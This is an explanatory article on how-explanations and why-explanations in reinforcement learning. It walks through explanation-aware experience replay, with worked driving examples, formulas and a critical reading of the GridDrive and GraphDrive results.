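# How-explanations, why-explanations and their combination: effects on learning by reinforcement learning agents and by people

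## How-explanations, why-explanations and two kinds of learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. It contributed to some of the best-known results in artificial intelligence, including AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, recounted in *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026). These agents usually make decisions with neural networks whose workings are opaque even to their designers. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make those decisions understandable.

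Explanations of an agent can serve two kinds of learner. One is a person who has to understand the agent, predict its behavior or learn a skill from it. The other is the agent itself, which may learn faster if someone adds an account of what happened to its experience. For either learner, an explanation may cover how the agent is doing or acting, why it acted or earned its reward, or both. Experiments are needed to find out which format works best for whom. But researchers use "how" and "why" in several senses, so two studies that seem to disagree may have tested different things.

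### Learning to drive by trial and error

Suppose an agent drives a car through a simulated town. At every step it receives a *state*, which is the information it can use to decide what to do. Here, that is the car's speed, the kind of road and the speed limit. It then chooses an *action*, such as accelerating, holding its speed or braking. The simulator moves the car to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that measures how good the immediate outcome was. In this example, the agent earns 0.6 for each stretch of road it covers within the limit, and loses 1 if it breaks the limit, which also ends the drive. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which give one action per state, from stochastic policies, which give a probability for each action.

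What counts for the agent is the whole run of rewards and not just the next one. Its *return* from step $t$ is

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, three lawful stretches bring 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486, or about 1.63. A car that speeds on the first stretch gets −1 and nothing after it. Roads and traffic vary from drive to drive, so no policy guarantees a particular return, and the agent's goal, in the definition of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, is the policy that does best in expectation.

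One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well thereafter. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the updated estimate minus the agent's original prediction. Suppose the agent is driving at 45 where the limit is 50, and rates accelerating at 0.4. It accelerates to 75, receives the penalty, and the drive ends. The updated estimate is −1 and the error is −1.4, so with $\alpha$ at 0.1 the rating falls to 0.26. It would take three more such penalties to push the rating below zero.

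The car does not need to speed three more times to get them. Q-learning is an *off-policy* method, which means that it can learn from experience produced by other policies, including the agent's own earlier ones. In experience replay, the agent stores each step as a state transition (the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation) in a replay buffer and trains repeatedly on transitions drawn from it. On-policy methods depend on fresh data from the current policy. Since every update changes the policy, samples from before an update cannot strictly be used for the next one, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) points out. The usual argument for off-policy learning is that it is more efficient, because the agent gets more out of each interaction, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes. Off-policy learning also makes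 it possible to use explanations, because a reason can be attached to a stored transition.

### Explanation as the answer to a question

Van Fraassen (1980), a philosopher of science, holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that why-questions are contrastive. For example, someone who asks why the car accelerated wants to know why it accelerated rather than held its speed. Peter Achinstein, in *The nature of explanation* (1983), starts instead from the act of explaining. He argues that one person explains something to another by answering a question with the intention of making the matter understandable, and that the listener understands by coming to know that the answer is correct. This account does not limit the question to "why". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* notes that answers to who-, what-, when- and where-questions can all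 be explanations. It would be odd to exclude answers to how-questions.

The purpose of the person asking also matters. Someone who asks why the electricity at home has gone off wants it back on, so Maxwell's equations are the wrong answer even though they are true. An answer must also have content. Saying that a man died because he ceased to live explains nothing. Critics find this notion of content too vague. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Achinstein admits so many kinds of question that it becomes hard to say what an act of explaining must contain to produce understanding. This vagueness matters little when an experimenter has fixed the question in advance.

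Achinstein's theory is harder to apply when the listener is a program. Sovrano, Raymond and Prorok (2021) cite him as a source of their approach in *Explanation-Aware Experience Replay in Rule-Dense Environments*, which sorts an agent's stored transitions by explanation. Their explanations are labels, and they grant that the agent does not have to understand them in the ordinary sense. Any representation will do, whether or not people can read it, provided that different explanations get different labels. They keep the idea that an explanation answers a question, and that the question should suit the learner, but they largely drop the intention to produce understanding. Much of what engineers offer to people also falls short of Achinstein's standard. According to *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021), his view does not count an answer that merely fills the blanks in a template as an explanation.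 Taken strictly, that would disqualify most dashboard messages.

### Three senses of "how" and two of "why"

Sovrano and colleagues use "how-explanation" to mean an explanation of how well the agent is doing, specifically whether it is doing better or worse than its own recent average. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), which tested spoken messages on people in a driving simulator, uses "how" for what action the car is taking, as in "Car is braking". *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), a catalogue of the questions that users ask about AI systems, uses "how" for the logic by which the system reaches its outputs in general.

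These are distinct meanings. Liao and colleagues list performance as a separate question from "How", and *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) answers it separately, with accuracy figures, the uncertainty of a prediction, and known strengths and limitations. Not everyone would accept "Car is braking" as an explanation. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, separates what-questions, which ask for facts, from how-questions, which ask for the causes whose removal would have prevented the event. By that test, the braking message answers a what-question. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, would class the message as descriptive because it restates what one can observe, though they add that people often offer descriptions as explanations. The message may still inform a driver who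 hears it before feeling the brakes.

"Why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction made in a New Statesman (2017) review of a book by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Gyevnar and colleagues call an answer to "how come?" mechanistic (the door opened because she kicked it) and an answer to "what for?" teleological (she opened the door to let her friends in). In reinforcement learning, the "how come?" question often concerns the reward, as it does for Sovrano and colleagues, whose why-explanations describe what caused the reward. The "what for?" question concerns the purpose of an action.

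All five senses apply to the moment when the car reached 75 on a road with a limit of 50:

| Question | Answer for the speeding car |
|---|---|
| How well is the agent doing? | Worse than its recent average. |
| How is it acting? | It is accelerating to 75. |
| How does its mechanism work? | It estimates the return from each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. |
| Why did it get this reward? | It got a penalty because 75 is over the limit of 50. |
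| Why did it act that way? | It accelerated in order to reach the next stretch of road sooner. |

The last two answers have almost nothing in common. The cause of the penalty is a traffic rule, but the purpose of the action was to make progress, which does not involve the rule. A learner who hears only the purpose could speed again without knowing that it breaks a rule.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) observes that an agent with no internal model of its surroundings essentially learns a habit rather than a goal, although the difference rarely matters when there is only one goal to pursue. Saying that a car controlled by such an agent sped "in order to" get ahead may be a convenient way to predict its behaviour, but it describes what the designers rewarded more surely than anything inside the agent.

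Some messages do not fit neatly under either heading. The why-message in the study by Koo and colleagues, "Obstacle ahead", concerns an action rather than a reward, but it gives the circumstance that triggered the action and leaves the driver to infer the purpose. Combined how-and-why explanations therefore also differ between studies. For Koo and colleagues, they join an action to a circumstance ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), while for Sovrano and colleagues they join an assessment of performance to a rule.

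### Medium and scope

Explanations that answer the same question can take different forms. Sovrano and colleagues distinguish rule-based explanations, which state the criterion, from case-based ones, which point to a similar example. If the driver of the speeding car asks why they got a penalty, the answer could be that the limit is 50 and anything above it brings a penalty, or that another car did 74 here and got a penalty too. Case-based explanations have a practical advantage for an agent that learns from a replay buffer, because its memory already consists of cases.

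Liao and colleagues map methods to questions along these lines. A set of rules that approximates a whole model can address "How" and sometimes "Why", "Why not" and "What if" as well; the contributions of particular features to a single prediction address "Why". Their scheme deliberately ignores whether the answer appears as text or as a picture. A saliency map, for instance, is a picture that marks the parts of the input with the most influence on the agent's choice, and for the speeding car it might light up the empty road and leave the speed-limit sign dark. A sentence could carry the same information, but a person would read it at a different speed and perhaps notice different things. (The survey by Saulières also sorts methods under the headings "What" and "How", where "How" means the way a method delivers its explanation. That is yet another use of the word.)

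Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the acceleration to 75. A global explanation covers the whole policy, for example, that this car accelerates whenever the road ahead is clear, regardless of the speed limit. Saulières places explanations of a particular sequence of steps between the two. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) describe relying on local explanations to build a global understanding as an open choice for designers. Some researchers describe the policy directly. Others explain many single decisions and expect people to piece the policy together. The second approach is harder for the person, who has to notice that the speeding episodes share a clear road rather than a time of day or type of weather.

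### What counts as having learned

The natural measure of an agent's learning is its return, the total reward it earns per drive, after training. A second measure is training speed, the number of steps the agent needs to reach a given return. An explanation could shorten training without raising the final return, or raise it only after a slow start, so a study that reports one measure may miss an effect on the other. A third measure is generalisation, the return in situations absent from training, such as a road with an unfamiliar combination of signs. All three measures depend on how the reward is defined. For example, a car that drove recklessly would score very well if the simulator never penalised speeding.

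People give no such number. Anderson and colleagues test a person's mental model, their working idea of how the agent decides, by asking them to describe the agent and predict its next action. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) add tests in which participants can pick the agent's goal from a list, say what would have to change for the agent to act differently, or carry out a task with the agent's help. The time participants take is a noisy indicator of mental effort.

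Each test has a weakness. Next actions can be easy to guess, and with three options a random guess is right a third of the time. People may also succeed at a task without any help from the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers therefore want every study to include a group that gets no explanation.

They also notice that some explanations give away the answer to the test used to evaluate them. An explanation that names the agent's next action cannot be fairly tested by asking people to predict that action, and the same is true of one that states the goal when the question is about the goal. So "Car is braking" and "in order to reach the next stretch" need another measure, such as how well the person drives. A ranking of formats by prediction alone would leave them out.

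Many studies ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation, or how much they trust the agent. These ratings record preferences and may be relevant to whether anyone would use the system. But Gyevnar and Towers argue that ratings alone cannot show that an explanation works, because a person may feel well informed while holding false beliefs about the agent. They prefer to measure whether the explanation changes what people do.

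### Why one learner's help may not be the other's

An explanation helps the agent learn if it leads to a better policy. A person who watches the agent often needs an accurate picture of the policy it already has, including its faults. An explanation that lets a passenger foresee the speeding is therefore useful even if the car drives no better. A person who wants to learn driving from the agent is closer to the agent's position, but still has to take in the explanation by reading, looking or listening.

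Learning from an explanation takes a person effort. Anderson and colleagues separate the effort inherent in a problem and the effort of learning and applying an explanation, both of which they consider worthwhile or at least necessary, from extraneous load, such as searching for the part of the explanation that matters. Extra detail can add to all three, and a driver has perhaps a second to take it in. An agent that trains on labelled memories has nothing to read and can replay a transition long after the event. Extra labels still affect its training, because they change which memories it replays and how often, but they do not overload it as extra detail can overload a person.

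People and agents also differ in background knowledge. A person knows what a speed limit is for and can draw a general lesson from one sentence. To the agent, the label "over the limit" is arbitrary and useful only because it groups certain transitions together. Even among people, the audience matters. Gyevnar and Towers note that an explanation suited to a researcher debugging an agent may not help an ordinary user decide how much to trust the agent.

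The speeding car shows how much the explanations that help an agent can differ from those that help a person. "Worse than average" can help to sort an agent's memories, but it doesn't help a passenger predict what is about to happen. "In order to reach the next stretch sooner" is much more useful to the passenger, but as a label in the replay buffer it would fit nearly every transition in which the car moved forward, so it would do little to sort them.

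## Sorting an agent's memory by explanation: the method

Explanation-aware experience replay is a way of training reinforcement learning agents in settings with many rules and exceptions, such as public roads. Sovrano and colleagues built it by changing only the replay buffer of an ordinary off-policy agent. They sort the buffer by explanation, and this affects which transitions the buffer keeps and which ones the agent replays. They started from prioritised experience replay, which selects transitions by TD error alone.

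### Prioritised experience replay

The simplest replay buffer gives every transition the same chance of replay. Suppose a buffer holds 12,000 transitions, and 12 of them involve an ambulance on an emergency call, which may legally exceed the speed limit. An agent that trains on 32 random transitions at a time will see one of these 12 roughly once in 31 rounds.

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, made the chance of replay depend on the TD error:

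$$P(\tau) = \frac{p_\tau^{\kappa}}{\sum_k p_k^{\kappa}}, \qquad p_\tau = |\delta_\tau| + \epsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is a transition, $\delta_\tau$ is its most recently calculated TD error, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps every chance above zero. The exponent $\kappa$ sets how strongly priority affects the chances. At 0 all transitions have equal chances, and at 1 the chance is proportional to the priority $p_\tau$. If the ambulance transitions have five times the priority of the rest and $\kappa$ is 1, the agent meets one about every six rounds. When Schaul and colleagues added the method to DQN, a standard Q-learning agent with a neural network, scores rose substantially on 41 of 49 Atari video games. The median score rose from 48% to 106%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%.

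A large TD error marks a transition as surprising, but an exception may surprise the agent only after it has learned the rule. Early in training, the agent has not yet connected speeding with penalties. An ambulance doing 75 on a road with a limit of 50 earns the usual 0.6, which is about what the agent expected, so the transition gets a low priority. Later, penalties to ordinary cars teach the agent that 75 is too fast for this road, and its neural network may apply this to ambulances too. Replaying the old transition would now correct the mistake, but its priority is still low because the program recalculates a TD error only when it replays the transition.

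Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that a transition with a low error on its first visit may wait so long for a replay that the buffer, which discards its oldest contents, drops it first. Their formula gives every transition some chance of replay, but a low-priority one may still be discarded before it is chosen. Kompella, Walsh and colleagues (2022), in *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay*, similarly object that transitions with no error under one policy may never be replayed after the policy changes. Once the agent has stopped speeding in ambulances, it produces new examples of doing so only when it experiments at random.

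Sampling by TD error does find some rare cases. In a preliminary experiment with images of handwritten digits, Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the training examples of the digits 0 to 4. Prioritised sampling used no information about the imbalance, yet it came close to the accuracy of a program that gave errors on the rare digits a hundred times the weight. That problem was easier than reinforcement learning, because the images stayed in the data set throughout training and their labels never changed, whereas a replay buffer loses its old transitions and the value of an action changes with the policy.

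### The explainer

Sovrano and colleagues object that TD error does not necessarily identify the cause of an event or what makes it exceptional. They therefore add an explainer, a function that takes transitions and returns an explanation. After each driving step, the explainer labels the new transition, and the program stores it in a *cluster*, a section of the buffer that holds only transitions with that label. To train the agent, the program picks a cluster, picks a transition from it, and updates the agent's estimates from the situation, action, reward and next situation.

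The agent never observes the label, which only affects which experiences it replays. Sovrano and colleagues compare the agent to Luke Skywalker taking flying lessons from Chewbacca. Luke does not understand Chewbacca's language, but with enough repetition he connects each growl with a kind of mistake. The comparison overstates what the agent receives, because Luke can hear the growls.

Sovrano and colleagues' method leaves the agent's inputs unchanged, so any off-policy algorithm can use it, and the finished policy can drive without the explainer. Including the rules in what the agent observes would be more direct, but they decided against it because even a small change in the rules could then require a lot of retraining. It would also be harder to tell whether a difference in performance came from the agent's design or from the complexity of the rules.

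The method needs an explainer to supply the reasons. In the driving simulators, this can be the machine-readable rulebook that determines the penalties. Setting a penalty already requires identifying which rule applies, so reporting that rule takes little extra work. Where the reward is only a number, a developer would have to write an explainer that recognises different kinds of event.

### Clusters for how, why and both

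Sovrano and colleagues compare three ways of dividing the buffer. HOW divides it into two clusters, "better" and "worse", according to whether the reward is above or below the agent's running mean. It needs no knowledge of the rules. The mean rises as the agent improves, so a reward that counts as better early in training may count as worse later.

WHY makes one cluster for each distinct reason. In Sovrano and colleagues' example of a football game, the clusters could be "goal", "offside" and "foul". If several reasons apply to a transition, it goes into the smallest of their clusters. For example, a car that drives at 75 through roadworks in heavy rain might break both a roadworks rule and a weather rule. If the roadworks cluster holds 40 transitions and the weather cluster holds 900, WHY labels the transition a roadworks violation. This helps fill the rarer cluster, but it makes the label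 depend on the state of the buffer, so an identical transition could get the other label later.

HOW+WHY makes a better and a worse cluster for every reason, such as "goal, better" and "goal, worse". The effect of this split depends on which reward the program compares with the mean, and Sovrano and colleagues describe the comparison in two ways. They explain the idea using the total reward of an episode, meaning one complete drive, but their clustering rule uses the rewards of the stored experience. Suppose a car covers ten stretches at 0.6 each and then speeds, which ends the drive with a reward of −1, the lowest possible, for an undiscounted total of 5. If the program compares totals and the mean drive earns 3, the speeding transition belongs to a better-than-average drive and goes into the cluster "over the limit, better". If the program compares the transition's own reward, the transition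 can never be better than average, and that cluster would stay empty.

### Abstraction, relevance and simplicity

The design follows three heuristics. *Abstraction* sets how finely the explanations divide the buffer. Two clusters may mix very different events, while forty would separate them but leave little room in each cluster. *Relevance* ranks the transitions within a cluster by TD error, as in ordinary prioritised replay. *Simplicity* governs the choice between clusters. The program adds up the priorities of the transitions in each cluster and is more likely to select clusters with higher sums.

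The last of these names is misleading. Sovrano and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that the simpler of two explanations for the same phenomenon is preferable. But "over the limit" and "exempt ambulance" are not rival explanations of one event, and the length or wording of a label plays no part in the sum. Simplicity here means that common cases tend to come first, as in a school curriculum, because a cluster with many transitions has many priorities to add up. (Whether people find simpler explanations more useful is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

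Choosing the cluster first changes less than one might expect. If the chances are exactly proportional to priority at both stages, the chance of replaying transition $\tau$ from cluster $c$ is

$$P(c)\,P(\tau \mid c) = \frac{\sum_{k \in c} p_k}{\sum_{k} p_k} \cdot \frac{p_\tau}{\sum_{k \in c} p_k} = \frac{p_\tau}{\sum_{k} p_k}$$

which is the formula for ordinary prioritised replay with $\kappa$ at 1. (Raising priorities to one power when choosing the cluster and to another when choosing the transition would break the equality.) For a given set of stored transitions, then, the sorting makes no difference. It matters because it changes which transitions the buffer stores in the first place.

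### How much room each explanation gets

A normal buffer drops its oldest transition whenever a new one arrives. Sovrano and colleagues protect small clusters from this. When their buffer is full, the program removes the oldest transition from among the clusters that exceed a minimum size. For a buffer with room for $N$ transitions and $|C|$ clusters, the minimum and maximum sizes are

$$S_{\min} = \frac{N}{|C|\,\xi}, \qquad S_{\max} = S_{\min} + (\xi - 1)\,|C|\,S_{\min}$$

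where $\xi$ is a setting of 1 or more. The maximum is simply the room left for one cluster when all the others are at their minimum. With 12,000 places and four clusters, the formulas give:

| $\xi$ | Smallest cluster | Largest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 5 | 600 | 10,200 |
| no upper limit | 0 | 12,000 |

At $\xi$ = 1 every cluster has room for 3,000 transitions. At $\xi$ = 3 a cluster may hold from 1,000 to 9,000, depending on how often the agent meets that kind of case. As $\xi$ grows, the protection disappears and the buffer behaves like ordinary prioritised replay.

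Ambulance transitions arrive once every thousand steps, so a normal buffer of this size holds about twelve of them and drops each one after 12,000 steps. A cluster of 3,000 keeps each one until 3,000 more have arrived, which takes three million steps. That gives the program plenty of time to replay an exception after the agent has learned the rule, but some of the transitions in the cluster will come from a very old policy.

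How much old experience an agent can use depends on its algorithm. Sovrano and colleagues tested DQN, which chooses from a fixed list of actions, and TD3 and SAC, which can set continuous quantities such as a steering angle. SAC also rewards the agent for varying its actions, and Sovrano and colleagues expect it to benefit from a higher $\xi$, which keeps the buffer closer to current behaviour. After trying several values, they chose a $\xi$ of 3 for SAC and 1 for DQN and TD3.

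Finer explanations divide the memory into more clusters, which leaves less room for each. Sovrano and colleagues' hardest set of traffic rules has 20 distinct explanations, so HOW+WHY can produce up to 40 clusters. With 12,000 places in memory and $\xi$ at 1, each of the 40 would get 300. If 19 of 20 explanations were for penalties and all the clusters were full and equal in size, penalties would fill 95% of the memory however well the agent drove. They warn that over-sampling penalties in this way can keep an agent from maximising its reward, especially where positive rewards are scarce. They suggest, among other things, creating more clusters for positive outcomes. They call such choices *explanation engineering*, an alternative to adjusting the rewards themselves.

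### Do common cases come first?

Whether common cases come first depends heavily on $\xi$. Suppose the four clusters are "within the limit", "over the limit", "road already visited" and "exempt ambulance". All are full, and driving within the limit is by far the most common case. The average priority is 0.5 for ambulance transitions and 0.1 for everything else.

| Buffer | Ambulance transitions stored | Ambulance share of replays | Largest share of any other cluster |
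|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prioritised replay | 12 | 0.5% | not divided into clusters |
| Clusters, $\xi$ = 3 | 1,000 | 31% | 56% (within the limit) |
| Clusters, $\xi$ = 1 | 3,000 | 62.5% | 12.5% (all three equal) |

At $\xi$ = 3 the common cluster holds 9,000 transitions, and its priorities sum to 900, compared with 500 for the ambulance cluster. The ambulance cluster would have the larger sum only if its transitions had more than nine times the average priority of the common ones. This fits the idea of a curriculum, because the agent mostly practises ordinary driving but sees far more ambulances than it would otherwise.

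At $\xi$ = 1, full clusters are all the same size, so the sum is the average priority times a constant and depends only on error. Clusters with a higher average error come first, however rare their cases are on the road. Rarity lowers a cluster's sum only while the cluster is still filling up. Sovrano and colleagues warn that, with equal sizes, the agent might tackle exceptions before the most common tasks and so take longer to find the best policy.

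Yet Sovrano and colleagues chose $\xi$ = 1 for two of their three algorithms, DQN and TD3. Once the clusters are full, what these two do is closer to "least well learned first" than to "simplest first". That may be a good strategy, and they also describe a cluster's total priority as a sign of how much the agent still has to learn about it. But if choosing clusters by summed priority helps DQN and TD3, a curriculum from common to rare cases is unlikely to be the reason. To measure the effect of choosing this way, the researchers also trained versions that pick clusters at random with equal chances. The next section reports the results.

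### Correcting for uneven replay

Replaying some transitions more often than others can distort what the agent learns. In an example from Kompella and colleagues, an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, but the program over-samples one of them, so the agent overestimates how often that outcome occurs. The problem does not arise if the same action in the same state always has the same result.

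Schaul and colleagues compensate by giving frequently replayed transitions smaller updates. Sovrano and colleagues adapt their correction to the two-stage draw. The chance of drawing a transition is the chance of picking its cluster times the chance of picking it within the cluster, so the weight on its update is

$$w_\tau = \frac{P(\bar{c} \cap \bar{\tau})}{P(c)\,P(\tau \mid c)}$$

where the numerator is the lowest such chance for any transition in the buffer. In the example with $\xi$ = 3, a typical ambulance transition has a chance of 0.3125 × 1/1,000, or 0.0003125. A typical transition within the limit has a chance of 0.5625 × 1/9,000, or 0.0000625, which is about the lowest in the buffer. The ambulance transition therefore gets a weight of 0.2. The agent replays it five times as often, and each replay counts for a fifth as much.

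The correction may be only partial. Schaul and colleagues start with a weak correction and strengthen it during training, reasoning that bias matters most near the end, when the estimates should be settling. Even a full correction compensates only for uneven draws from the buffer, not for its uneven contents. Ambulances were 0.1% of the agent's experience, but they occupy 8.3% of the buffer at $\xi$ = 3 and 25% at $\xi$ = 1, and the correction leaves these proportions unchanged. Without this surplus, the clusters would help little with rare exceptions.

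### Other divided memories

Schaul and colleagues mention a 2015 method that already divided the replay buffer, keeping positive and negative rewards in separate buckets and replaying a fixed share from each. HOW resembles it but moves the dividing line as the agent improves.

Kompella and colleagues' event tables are closer to WHY. An expert names important events, such as overtaking another car in a race, and each event gets its own table. The table also stores the steps that led up to the event, because over-sampling isolated events would do little to improve the agent's estimates of earlier situations. A default table holds all recent experience, and the designer sets the share of training data that comes from each table. In an experiment in a small three-room grid, repeated 30 times, prioritised replay sped up learning, but results varied erratically between runs. Agents using event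 tables learned faster and more steadily, and adding TD-error priorities to the tables improved learning further.

These results support the general idea of combining meaningful categories with TD error, but they do not apply directly to explanation-aware replay, which has no rule for keeping the steps that lead up to an event. When a car brakes too late and enters a school road at 75, the violation goes to one cluster and the late braking to another. The buffer may discard the braking first, leaving the agent with many examples of the penalty but few of the decision that caused it.

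Agents for commercial-scale games still use event tables. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) describes using them to store experience of different playing styles separately, so that the dominant styles do not crowd out the rest. *ERCI*, a later replay method that uses causal inference, is "explainable" in the more usual sense that its explanations are for people.

### From explaining to people to explaining to agents

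The three heuristics come from research on explaining automated decisions to the people they affect. In *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI*, Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2020) argue that no fixed explanation can suit everyone, so people should find their own path through a space of possible explanations. In their example, a father asks a messaging service to delete his 14-year-old son's account. The system refuses because European law sets the age of consent to data processing at 16 but lets countries lower it, and Italy chose 14. As with the ambulance, the answer depends on an exception to a general rule.

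*From Philosophy to Interfaces* turned the approach into software that organises documents for a reader. Sovrano and colleagues then kept the names of the heuristics for their agents but changed what they do:

| Heuristic | For a person reading documents | For an agent replaying transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Pick out the concepts that need an overview | Decide how finely to divide the buffer |
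| Relevance | Order the passages by how well they answer a question | Favour transitions with a large TD error |
| Simplicity | Remove redundant passages and links to shorten the reader's path | Favour clusters with a high summed priority |

Simplicity changed the most. For readers it removes material, while for agents it decides which material to practise next.

Two user studies tested the software. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* recruited 103 people online and kept the answers of 97. Participants answered seven questions about a bank's automated refusal of a loan. One group saw a fixed explanation and could search the web. The other group could click on terms to open overviews that answered general questions, including how, why, what and what for. The overviews led to significantly more correct answers (p = 0.036), but people did not find them more satisfying and rated them as more cumbersome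 (p = 0.004).

In *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) came closer to testing how- and why-explanations specifically. They gave 68 students one of three tools for understanding the loan system, and 55 of them went on to a second system that predicts heart disease. The first tool gave a fixed explanation with more than 50 pages of background. The second, the How-Why Narrator, reorganised the same material into answers to how- and why-questions. The third also answered other kinds of question and let students type their own.

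On the loan quiz, students with the How-Why Narrator did better than those with the fixed explanation, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.050). On the heart disease quiz there was no clear difference (p = 0.35). Students with the fullest tool did better than those with the fixed explanation on both quizzes (p = 0.009 and p = 0.032). Of these two results, only the one on the loan quiz remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Each quiz also included a what-question that the How-Why Narrator could not answer, which put it at a disadvantage.

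The studies give little reason to think that combining how- and why-explanations works especially well, even for people, because no group received only how-explanations or only why-explanations. "How" also had nothing to do with performance in these studies, where students read about how an account becomes delinquent or how to prevent a stroke.

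## Sorting an agent's memory by explanation: the driving results

In 2021, Sovrano and colleagues tested explanation-aware replay in two driving simulators of their own, GridDrive and GraphDrive. Their agents sorted stored transitions by HOW (whether the reward was better or worse than average), by WHY (the reason for the reward) or by HOW+WHY. The baseline was the same agent with ordinary prioritised replay. HOW+WHY clearly performed best on the harder GridDrive tasks. In GraphDrive, using the reasons usually helped, often a lot, but the scores changed so much between two versions of the paper that it is unclear whether adding HOW to WHY made a difference.

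### The two simulators

GridDrive is a grid of 15 by 15 cells. Each cell is a piece of road with a type, such as motorway or school road, and sometimes a complication such as roadworks, an accident or bad weather. The speed limit depends on the road and on the vehicle's properties, such as whether it is on an emergency call. At each step the agent chooses one of four directions and a speed of up to 12. It can observe its own vehicle, the neighbouring cells and a map of the cells it has visited. If it enters a new cell within the limit, its reward is its speed, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It gets no reward for a cell it has already visited, and breaking the limit gives a reward of −1 and ends the drive. The best policy is to go as fast as each limit allows without revisiting cells.

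GraphDrive uses the same traffic rules on a network of roads and junctions, where the agent has to control the car as well as obey the rules. It can steer up to 45 degrees either way, speed up by at most 1 metre per second squared and brake by up to 7. Leaving the road or making a U-turn away from a junction brings a penalty of 1 and ends the drive. In the version with *dense* rewards, the agent earns its rescaled speed at every moment it spends lawfully on a new road. In the version with *sparse* rewards, it earns 1 for reaching a new junction and nothing for driving correctly before then.

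Both simulators generate new roads and a new vehicle for every drive, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. Each can run with any of three rulesets:

| Ruleset | Road properties | Vehicle properties | Distinct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Medium | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Hard | 9 | 6 | 20 |

### Training and scoring

The researchers tested DQN in GridDrive, and TD3 and SAC in GraphDrive. With three rulesets, and two kinds of reward in GraphDrive, there were 15 comparisons. Each agent collected 40 million steps of experience. The researchers kept the default neural network designs, which were small, with layers of around 256 units.

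Each agent's score is its median reward per drive in the best of 20 training segments, each 2 million steps long. This measures peak performance, regardless of when the agent reaches its peak or whether its performance later collapses. The results therefore do not show whether explanations made learning faster.

Sovrano and colleagues do not say how many times they trained each agent. Training involves a lot of chance, so researchers usually repeat it with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a run. The range next to each score in the paper covers the middle half of the values within the best segment of training. It shows how much the score fluctuated during that segment, but is little guide to how a second agent with the same design would have done.

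### Results with dense rewards

These are the scores in the final version of the paper, which the journal accepted in November 2021:

| Task | Baseline | HOW | WHY | HOW+WHY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridDrive Easy (DQN) | 17.13 | 14.84 | 13.68 | 14.70 |
| GridDrive Medium (DQN) | 7.99 | 7.59 | 8.06 | 11.62 |
| GridDrive Hard (DQN) | 1.99 | 1.97 | 1.75 | 3.14 |
| GraphDrive Easy (SAC) | 65.90 | 79.46 | 138.81 | 141.11 |
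| GraphDrive Medium (SAC) | 65.78 | 76.61 | 112.16 | 111.40 |
| GraphDrive Hard (SAC) | 26.85 | 22.92 | 32.14 | 32.58 |
| GraphDrive Easy (TD3) | 75.48 | 0.00 | 88.75 | 103.72 |
| GraphDrive Medium (TD3) | 75.48 | 41.31 | 64.80 | 78.34 |
| GraphDrive Hard (TD3) | −0.01 | −0.01 | 20.65 | 14.54 |

On GridDrive Medium and Hard, neither HOW nor WHY alone did much better than the baseline, but the combination beat it by 45% and 58%, respectively. Sovrano and colleagues do not explain why the two work together. It may be because rewards in GridDrive depend on speed. A reason such as "within the limit" puts a car driving very slowly on a motorway in the same cluster as one driving just under the limit, and the better-or-worse label could separate them.

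Alternatively, the number of labels may matter more than their content, since HOW+WHY can divide the memory into twice as many groups as WHY. The researchers could have tested this with an agent that had the same number of arbitrary labels, but they report no such agent.

The absolute scores on GridDrive Hard are low. If each new cell earned 0.6 and every drive ended in a penalty, the baseline's 1.99 would correspond to about five lawful cells and the combination's 3.14 to about seven. On GridDrive Easy, where the agent had only five explanations to learn, the baseline scored highest, so sorting the memory lowered performance overall.

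With SAC in GraphDrive, why-explanations account for nearly all the improvement. On the Easy ruleset, WHY scored more than twice as high as the baseline, and adding HOW raised the score from 138.81 to 141.11. HOW alone did better than the baseline on Easy and Medium but worse on Hard.

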